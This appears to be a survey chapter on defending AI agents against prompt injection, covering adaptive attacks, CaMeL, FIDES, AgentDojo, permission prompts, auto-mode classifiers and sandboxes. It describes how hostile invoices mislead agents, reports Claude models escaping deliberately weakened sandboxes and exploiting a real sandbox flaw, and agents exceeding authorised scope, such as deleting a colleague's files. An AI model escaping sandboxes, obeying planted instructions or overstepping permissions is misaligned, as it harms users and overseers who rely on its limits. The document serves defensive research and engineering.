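*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks beat all 12 published defences it retested. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The 12 included defences based on training, on filters and on carefully worded prompts. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time when they were adaptive.

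These are success rates for attackers with plenty of time and computing power and, in some tests, more feedback than a real defence would give an outsider, so they do not mean that 96 of every 100 malicious emails would work. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could withstand a determined attacker, and didn't try to measure the resources the attacks required. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well send most of the malicious mail a small office receives.

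The results also suggest that testing should include human attackers, who found ways through in every case, including some that automated attacks missed. On one subset of the tests, an automated method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues want companies to give human testers full details of the defences. They also report that training a model against a fixed collection of attacks does not protect it against new ones. In earlier work on image recognition, training became effective only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI trains its browser agent in a similar way.

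A good adaptive test can show which of two defences better resists the same attackers, how much money each one costs, and how many requests each one refuses. Because untried attacks may still work, as Anderson's panel noted in 1972, the test cannot establish a maximum failure rate for either defence.

When Anthropic tested the two-classifier design, testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the programme then found several, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

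### Repeated attacks on Claude

Anthropic obtained its figures for Claude Opus 4.7, roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The security company Gray Swan runs this benchmark to test how easily prompt injection misleads an agent. For independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each, the rate after 100 would be

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

The comparison is too loose to show that repeated attacks are less dangerous than the formula predicts. "Roughly 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would put the prediction between 4.9% and 13.9%. A true rate of 0.057% would give 5.5%, in line with the measured result.

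The attempts aren't independent either. As with the older Opus 4.5, differences between tasks probably lower the measured rate, while attackers who learn from their failures raise it. The two effects may largely cancel out here but not for another model.

Later models appear to resist prompt injection better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card.

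### Telling an agent where its limits are

Some unwanted actions involve no attacker, as when a Claude model escapes its sandbox to finish a task. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, a study at Anthropic, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes they had deliberately weakened, and placed something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

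*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a news report in Chinese, says that the test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a stronger outer sandbox that protects real systems. A task may stress urgency or require the model to search for something, but never instructs or permits it to leave the sandbox. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

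The researchers counted attempts to reach outside separately from misaligned use, in which a model used what it found there without reasonable grounds for thinking it was allowed to. 杨 reports that misaligned use fell from 25.8% of cases for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The newer models still often reached outside. Anthropic hasn't fully established why misaligned use fell, though its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

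The easiest remedy was to tell models the rules. O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. According to 杨, the researchers described the sandbox and its limits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They also told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission for something. These two steps alone reduced attempts by 68–96%, depending on the model, and brought the rate for the newest models down to about 2% or less.

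Such a large effect suggests that many of the attempts came from uncertainty about what was allowed. An office could do the same in a few sentences, for example by telling the agent that it may read the supplier records but must ask before opening anything else. This would help less against a hostile invoice, which can contain its own instructions, or against a model that knowingly breaks the rules.

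The researchers also gave the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and used a classifier to check each action before it ran. With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

A rate of 2% still means about 20 attempts in 1,000 equally tempting tasks. Ordinary work is usually less tempting, and Anthropic cautions that these figures don't estimate how often escapes happen in real use. But escapes also happen outside Siren. Anthropic reports that during external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Clear instructions might have made the model less likely to try, but the files would have stayed accessible until someone fixed the sandbox.

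## Experiments on designs that restrict what a misled agent can do

Better training makes the office agent less likely to follow instructions in a hostile invoice, but an agent that does follow them can still do everything its tools permit. Some designers therefore assume, as the NCSC advises, that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model, and they restrict what a misled agent can do. These restrictions also prevent the agent from doing some useful tasks, so experiments have to measure the work lost as well as the attacks stopped.

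### Combinations of access to avoid

The simplest designs only restrict what one agent may have at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to collect the data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three prevents that kind of theft, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a payment to the wrong account, which need not reveal private data.

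Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person approve its actions, or some other reliable check. The invoice agent needs all three. The office could comply by letting the agent open mail only from known suppliers, though a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. The office could also have the bookkeeper confirm every payment. It can't take away the agent's access to sensitive systems, because the agent's job is to use the bank account.

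An agent can sometimes change its combination partway through a task. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with internet access and permanently loses it before opening internal systems. The rule does not protect against the agent's own mistakes, or against a user who confirms a warning without reading it.

### Six design patterns

The Rule of Two doesn't cover how to build an agent that needs all three properties and can't wait for a person at every step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to restrict the agent's structure instead. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

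| Pattern | What it forbids | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Returning the results of an action to the model | Nothing through those results |
| Plan-then-execute | Adding actions after reading outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Giving tools to the models that read individual documents | Get its own document wrongly classified |
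| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has the tools | Falsify a value that a planned action uses |
| Code-then-execute | Departing from a program written in advance | Falsify a value that the program uses |
| Context-minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt after the model has turned it into an action | Influence that first action |

One example is an agent that looks through files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. In a careless design, a hostile file could make the agent read other files and send them to an attacker. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is sent to accounting, which its author could also have achieved with an ordinary fake invoice.

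Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Each design pattern makes an agent less general, so a developer has to choose one that still lets the agent do its job.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had suggested two years earlier. In that pattern, a "privileged" model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, without reading them.

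*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model still follows its plan, but sends the document to the attacker.

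CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. It knows which tools exist but has seen no outside content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. If a step has to extract something from free text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format such as an email address.
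3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool, the values passed to it and their tags. The policy allows the call or refuses it, and the system can also ask the user.

The tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. Hardy used the same word for tokens that give a program permission to use a file, whereas CaMeL's tags describe data. The interpreter and the policies contain no AI, so this part of the system is a deterministic control. A model still writes the program that the interpreter runs, and that program may be wrong.

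### The invoice agent under CaMeL

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice that arrived this morning. The privileged model might write this program:

```
invoice = read_invoice(today)
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find supplier, amount, account", invoice)
pay(details.account, details.amount)
```

The privileged model never receives the invoice's hidden instructions to pay a different account and send back the supplier list. The quarantined model receives them and may follow them, but it can only return a false answer. No line of the program sends the supplier list anywhere, so that part of the attack fails even if the quarantined model is completely misled.

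The false account number gets further, becoming the value of `details.account`, which the interpreter has tagged as coming from the mail. The interpreter refuses the call if the policy permits payments only to accounts that the user or the supplier register provided. If the policy permits payment to any account printed on an invoice, the thief gets the money even though CaMeL has worked as designed.

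A better program would take only the supplier's name from the invoice and look up the account number in the register. The policy must then accept an account from the register even though the program found it using a name from the mail. Planted text could still name the wrong registered supplier or inflate the amount. O'Reilly recommends checking a proposed payment against the company's own records instead of figures in an email, and its sample rules for a purchasing agent require human approval above $10,000. The office would still want the bank's payment cap to limit losses in cases its policy doesn't cover.

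### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, with every call satisfying the security policy. Outside data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but cannot add a new one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model of dual-LLM agents, where an injection cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong.

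The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user is honest, and the request contains no hostile text. If the bookkeeper pastes a stranger's email into the request, the privileged model reads it as an instruction.
- The tools the system trusts deserve that trust. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, list the user's prompt, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools as trusted. If a thief has already changed the supplier register, the correct lookup returns the thief's account.
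- The tags and policies are correct.
- The quarantined model does not choose the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes this an explicit condition of the guarantee for dual-LLM systems.
- The interpreter has no exploitable flaw, and the agent has no route to its tools that avoids it. These are Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor in a new setting.

Even if all of these hold, the agent's answer may be false. For example, a hostile email can make the agent leave an important message out of its inbox summary, because policies on tool calls don't check whether a summary is accurate.

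A program can also leak a secret through the branch it takes. Suppose it sends "Yes, Tuesday works" if the company is about to be sold and "Sorry, I'm busy" if it isn't. Neither message contains confidential data, so neither is tagged confidential, but a recipient who knows the program learns the secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that follow data but ignore branching are inadequate for some plans.

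CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan can fail at its last step after a lot of work. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before anything runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states, and a model checker examines every path through the diagram for violations. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the offending path and tries to repair the plan.

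The office could use this method to require that no path reaches a payment before the supplier check. It could also require that every path ends with the invoice either paid or passed to the bookkeeper, which an ordinary monitor cannot enforce. The method treats loops cautiously, so it rejects some safe plans.

### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan the whole task in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Information-flow control means labelling data and restricting where labelled data may go. In FIDES, one label records whether data are trusted and another records who may read them. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter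 labels.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without any attacker. Alex's agent is answering email. One message, from Priya, contains unreleased sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Only people allowed to read both messages may read a reply based on both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the resulting set, so the agent must ask before sending him the reply. If Priya had copied him on her message, the set would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply without asking.

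FIDES applies two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it, and it may send data only to people allowed to read them. Applied strictly, these rules have the same drawback as Bell and LaPadula's, because after reading one stranger's email the agent could do very little for the rest of the session.

To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the main model can pass to tools without seeing the contents. If the main model needs information from those contents, it queries a quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, far too little to hold a new instruction. A policy can therefore let the main model see such an answer and act on it. An attacker can still turn a "no" into a "yes", so both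 answers must lead to acceptable actions.

FIDES does not prevent the leak through branches. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would mean forbidding almost all visible actions after the agent has read something secret.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these designs have been tested on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. In each security test case, an agent works on a user's task while data it reads contain an attacker's instructions. The four simulated environments are an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

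Costa and colleagues ran several agents on it, all using GPT-4o. The table gives the average share of tasks each agent completed across the four environments when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
| Agent that never sees untrusted text, with policies | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
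| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both run under the same policies. Its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. Stronger models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1 and no policies, FIDES came within about 6 percentage points of the basic agent.

The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look. The researchers labelled as untrusted every field in which the benchmark places an attack, which nobody can do for attacks that haven't happened yet. They also inspected by hand the attacks that appeared to succeed and discounted those they considered misjudged, including three for FIDES with policies. The experiment shows that FIDES enforces its labels, but not that a company would label its own data correctly.

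*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL independently. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own competing design, also called SecureClaw, keeps the ordinary loop. It completed 59 tasks, but slightly more attacks succeeded against it. CaMeL's developers had written that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, as quoted by Willison. *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter, so the setup may account for some of the incomplete tasks.

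TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), is another successor that works without a complete advance plan. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack except one, which was arguably scored incorrectly. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a planted review recommending a different one, and the benchmark counted any mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker.

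All of these results come from fixed attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version of the benchmark in which another model keeps revising the planted text based on whether it worked. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective against adaptive attacks. This supports limiting actions over trying to recognise hostile text, although Ma and colleagues also found that most of the ten defences they tested were either insecure or prevented a lot of useful work.

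The extra computation seems moderate. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that a related defence, which plans in isolation, used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo without attacks. FIDES needs an additional model call for every question about hidden data, and its developers had not tried to make it efficient. For most offices, losing the tasks the agent can no longer finish would probably matter more than the extra tokens.

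### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among agents, with one agent calling others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee does not hold in this arrangement, even if every agent uses CaMeL correctly.

In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, had them summarised, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained planted text, but the first two agents kept to their plans. The text lost its label when the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent trusted the request because it came from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

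The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps their labels attached. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is reassuring only about the benchmark's own attacks, because the demonstration shows that an attack aimed at the gap can succeed. The tests used no security policies, so the figures measure only how well the plans resisted attack.

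### Tasks in which outside text must decide the next step

The most serious objection to these designs is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. An agent told to "deal with the requests in my inbox" can't fix its plan in advance, because the steps depend on the requests. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos writes that pilot projects fail when companies restrict their agents too much, and that agents need enough freedom to be useful.

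Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to see outside data before it can choose its actions, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of these, as its policies required. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, places more emphasis on such cases by including helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026).

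These tasks are also the easiest for attackers to exploit. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the text than when the user specified what to do. An agent told to follow the instructions in a document has no clear basis for rejecting one of them.

Designers' first reply is that many decisions need only a small amount of outside information. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that checks email for meeting requests. A quarantined model answers yes or no, and if the answer is yes, the agent extracts the details and creates a calendar entry. A hostile email can cause an unwanted meeting but nothing worse. This works when the designer can list the possible next steps and accept that an attacker may choose among them.

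A second approach is to ask a person only when untrusted text has influenced a consequential step. Labels can make these questions rarer and more informative, since the software can show where the suspect data came from. This approach still relies on someone reading the question.

Better models also help, but they cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL reduced performance only modestly for the strongest models. The gains come from better use of variables and quarantined queries.

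Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would accept the loss and build narrower agents. That suits the invoice agent, which needs only a supplier's name and an amount from each invoice. The objection still applies for anyone who wants a general assistant that handles arbitrary requests from strangers without supervision.

### Whether products use these designs

In spring 2026 McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, giving Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI as examples. This was nearly true, but it soon needed qualifying.

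Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced that FIDES was now part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft and GitHub have also added information-flow control to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Both versions are experimental, and developers or users have to switch them on. The Copilot CLI version does not yet cover all tools.

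The default settings leave gaps. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats data as trusted and public if it comes from a tool that the developer forgot to label, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this. GitHub's labels mark everything in a private code repository as trusted, so they give no protection against a hostile passage that an employee has copied into the repository.

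Google adopted part of the idea earlier, in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" inspired partly by CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern. This separate model receives a summary of each proposed action but none of the web page's raw text, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Chrome also limits which websites the agent may use for a task.

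Chrome's main planning model reads untrusted pages and chooses each step based on their content, so the browser does not have CaMeL's guarantee. The critic is a probabilistic control. A hostile page cannot send it instructions directly, but the critic can wrongly approve an action that looks reasonable in summary, such as a payment for the right amount to the wrong account.

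## What products in use show about approvals and sandboxes

Chrome's agent also tries to pause and ask the user before completing a purchase, according to Parker. A user who reads the question carefully might notice the wrong account number. Parker gives no figures on how often people do, but the makers of coding agents have published some. Coding agents ask for permission much more often than a shopping agent would, because most steps in a programming task change a file or run a command.

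### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's own computer. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this could work because most users are developers, who can read a command and judge what it will do. But Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of the prompts and that signs of "approval fatigue" had appeared within weeks, with people paying less attention to each prompt the more they saw. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

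A company reported these figures about its own product, and the May account has no controlled comparison. But the figures describe people doing their own work rather than taking part in a laboratory experiment.

Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, and even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve those, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. That gap is better evidence of carelessness, but the comparison is loose because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

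Anthropic later tested how much attention people pay to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

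The testers were working in a test environment, so they risked little by clicking "approve". Developers probably take more care with their own files. The low stakes don't explain the decline over a session, because they stayed the same throughout, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A bookkeeper who confirms 20 payments a day would pass 50 prompts on the third day, though the effect may reset overnight.

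Many people also get rid of the approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI has seen the same habit among users of Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", although such commands can do almost anything.

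Experienced Claude Code users step in when the work goes off course instead of checking every step. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often but also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic considers this kind of supervision fallible too, because noticing that the work has gone wrong takes skill and attention, and becomes harder as commands grow more complicated or several agents run at once.

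### The automatic approver

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces the user for most decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles each action:

1. The software allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions covered by narrow rules the user has written. It ignores rules that would allow almost any command.
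2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes.
3. It sends everything else, including commands and web requests, to a fast classifier that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the fast check objects, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing, and the second answer counts.
5. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to a person.

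The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue its way past the check, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent took a job number from a reliable record or made it up.

Anthropic tested the approver on its employees' ordinary work, on simulated data theft and on "overeager" actions. An overeager agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised, for example by deleting shared work when asked to tidy up.

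| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 simulated ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

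Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was much safer than switching the checks off, but arguably less safe than carefully reviewing every action. The study of paid testers suggested that few people review actions that carefully. The approver blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

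In the study, a tired reviewer also added little to the classifier. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

Data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those in auto mode, as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskier work.

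Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the approver helps, because the success rate against Claude models without it was only 0.09%, or less than one attempt in 720. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, and would rather keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach.

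### What outside researchers found

The independent results are much worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that left some aspect of the permitted action unclear, such as which files it covered. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often edited a file to get the same effect. Even among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of those that went too far.

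Ji and colleagues stress that they chose deliberately ambiguous tasks, so their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated what causes the misses in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same tasks on three products and found that the approver allowed actions outside the permitted scope 54% of the time in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

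Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. One request was to delete old experiment files, without specifying whose. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own, but the approver let the agent delete a colleague's. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the three approvers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the approvers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents, when given the same rules from the start, attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

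An approver can't enforce an unwritten rule, and stronger models didn't reliably fix this. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's experiments with clearly described sandboxes suggest that this is also the easiest of these problems to solve. Even without the rule, a careful human assistant might have done better by asking whose files they were.

Clear instructions don't help when a command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One was a deployment program that also overwrote source code, and the other was a routine database step that also deleted three tables. A person reading the commands would probably have approved either one. The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of what changed. Approval with the report takes about three seconds,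 roughly as long as without it.

### Approval only at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI combines a sandbox with an automatic approver called Auto-review. Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and a separate agent considers only requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven.
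- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. The other three led to a question for the user.

With manual approval, users would have faced all 720 questions. In OpenAI's tests, which used synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. That figure isn't comparable with the 83% for Claude Code, because Anthropic used real cases.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Testers misled it into approving commands, and it never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox. A model that hides its intentions could also make a harmful request look ordinary.

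### Three ways to isolate an agent

*Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, distinguishes approvals, which determine whether an agent must ask the user before running an action, from sandboxes, which limit what the action can reach once it runs. Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main products.

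Claude.ai, the chat service, runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container is an isolated space for running programs that starts faster than a simulated computer. If a user asks for an analysis of a spreadsheet, Claude writes a program and runs it in the container, whose files last only for that session. This setup suits people who want a calculation or a document and don't need an agent to work on their own machine. A misled agent can ruin the work in that session, but it can't reach the user's computer. The container doesn't limit what Claude does through accounts the user has linked to it, such as a mailbox. Anthropic's main concern is protecting its servers and keeping customers' data separate.

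Developers need an agent that can use the files and programs on their own computers, so Claude Code relies on a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The agent's commands, and any programs they start, can change files only in the project folder. Network traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox needs both limits because an agent with open network access could send private files out, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

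Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it also reduced accidents. The agent can still damage anything in the project folder, and by default it can read files elsewhere. A part of Claude Code outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so planted instructions or one careless click can lead to a command running without the sandbox.

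Sandboxes have very different default settings across products. Codex starts with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In Visual Studio Code, turning on the sandbox doesn't block outgoing traffic, and the editor's built-in file tools aren't sandboxed.

Claude Cowork is meant for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command. It runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only a folder the user chooses and a settings folder. The user can make the chosen folder read-only, or allow changes but no deletions. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which receives only a limited access token that can expire or be withdrawn without affecting the user's own login.

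If the bookkeeper chose a folder containing the supplier list and this year's invoices, a misled agent could alter all of them. Forbidding deletions would not fully protect the files, because the agent could still destroy their contents by overwriting them.

Anthropic has since loosened the design. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant exceptions. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept inside only the code that the agent executes. Anthropic says this made little difference to security. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some need databases on the user's computer. The virtual machine therefore no longer limits those tools, and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

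| Design | Whom it suits | What the agent can still damage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container | People who need a calculation or a document | The session's files; linked accounts | No access to local files |
| Operating-system sandbox | Developers who can judge a command | The project folder; anything the user approves outside it | Relies on the user's judgement |
| Virtual machine | Office workers without technical training | The chosen folder; linked accounts; whatever local tools can reach | Slow to start, and hard for security software to inspect |

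Microsoft also plans to match isolation to the job in Windows. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) proposes light isolation of single programs for coding agents, separate desktop sessions for long-running work, and disposable cloud computers for agents that a company manages centrally. Microsoft announced most of this as an early preview in June, so there is not yet evidence here of how well it works.

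### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Anthropic is unusually frank about what went wrong, but its account doesn't show how common such failures are, because the company chose which ones to describe and may not know of others. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, so these cases are easier to believe than its success rates.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code with the same cause. When a developer opens a project from the internet, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder, but it used to process the project's settings before asking. In the most direct case, those settings could make it run a stranger's code. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the settings.

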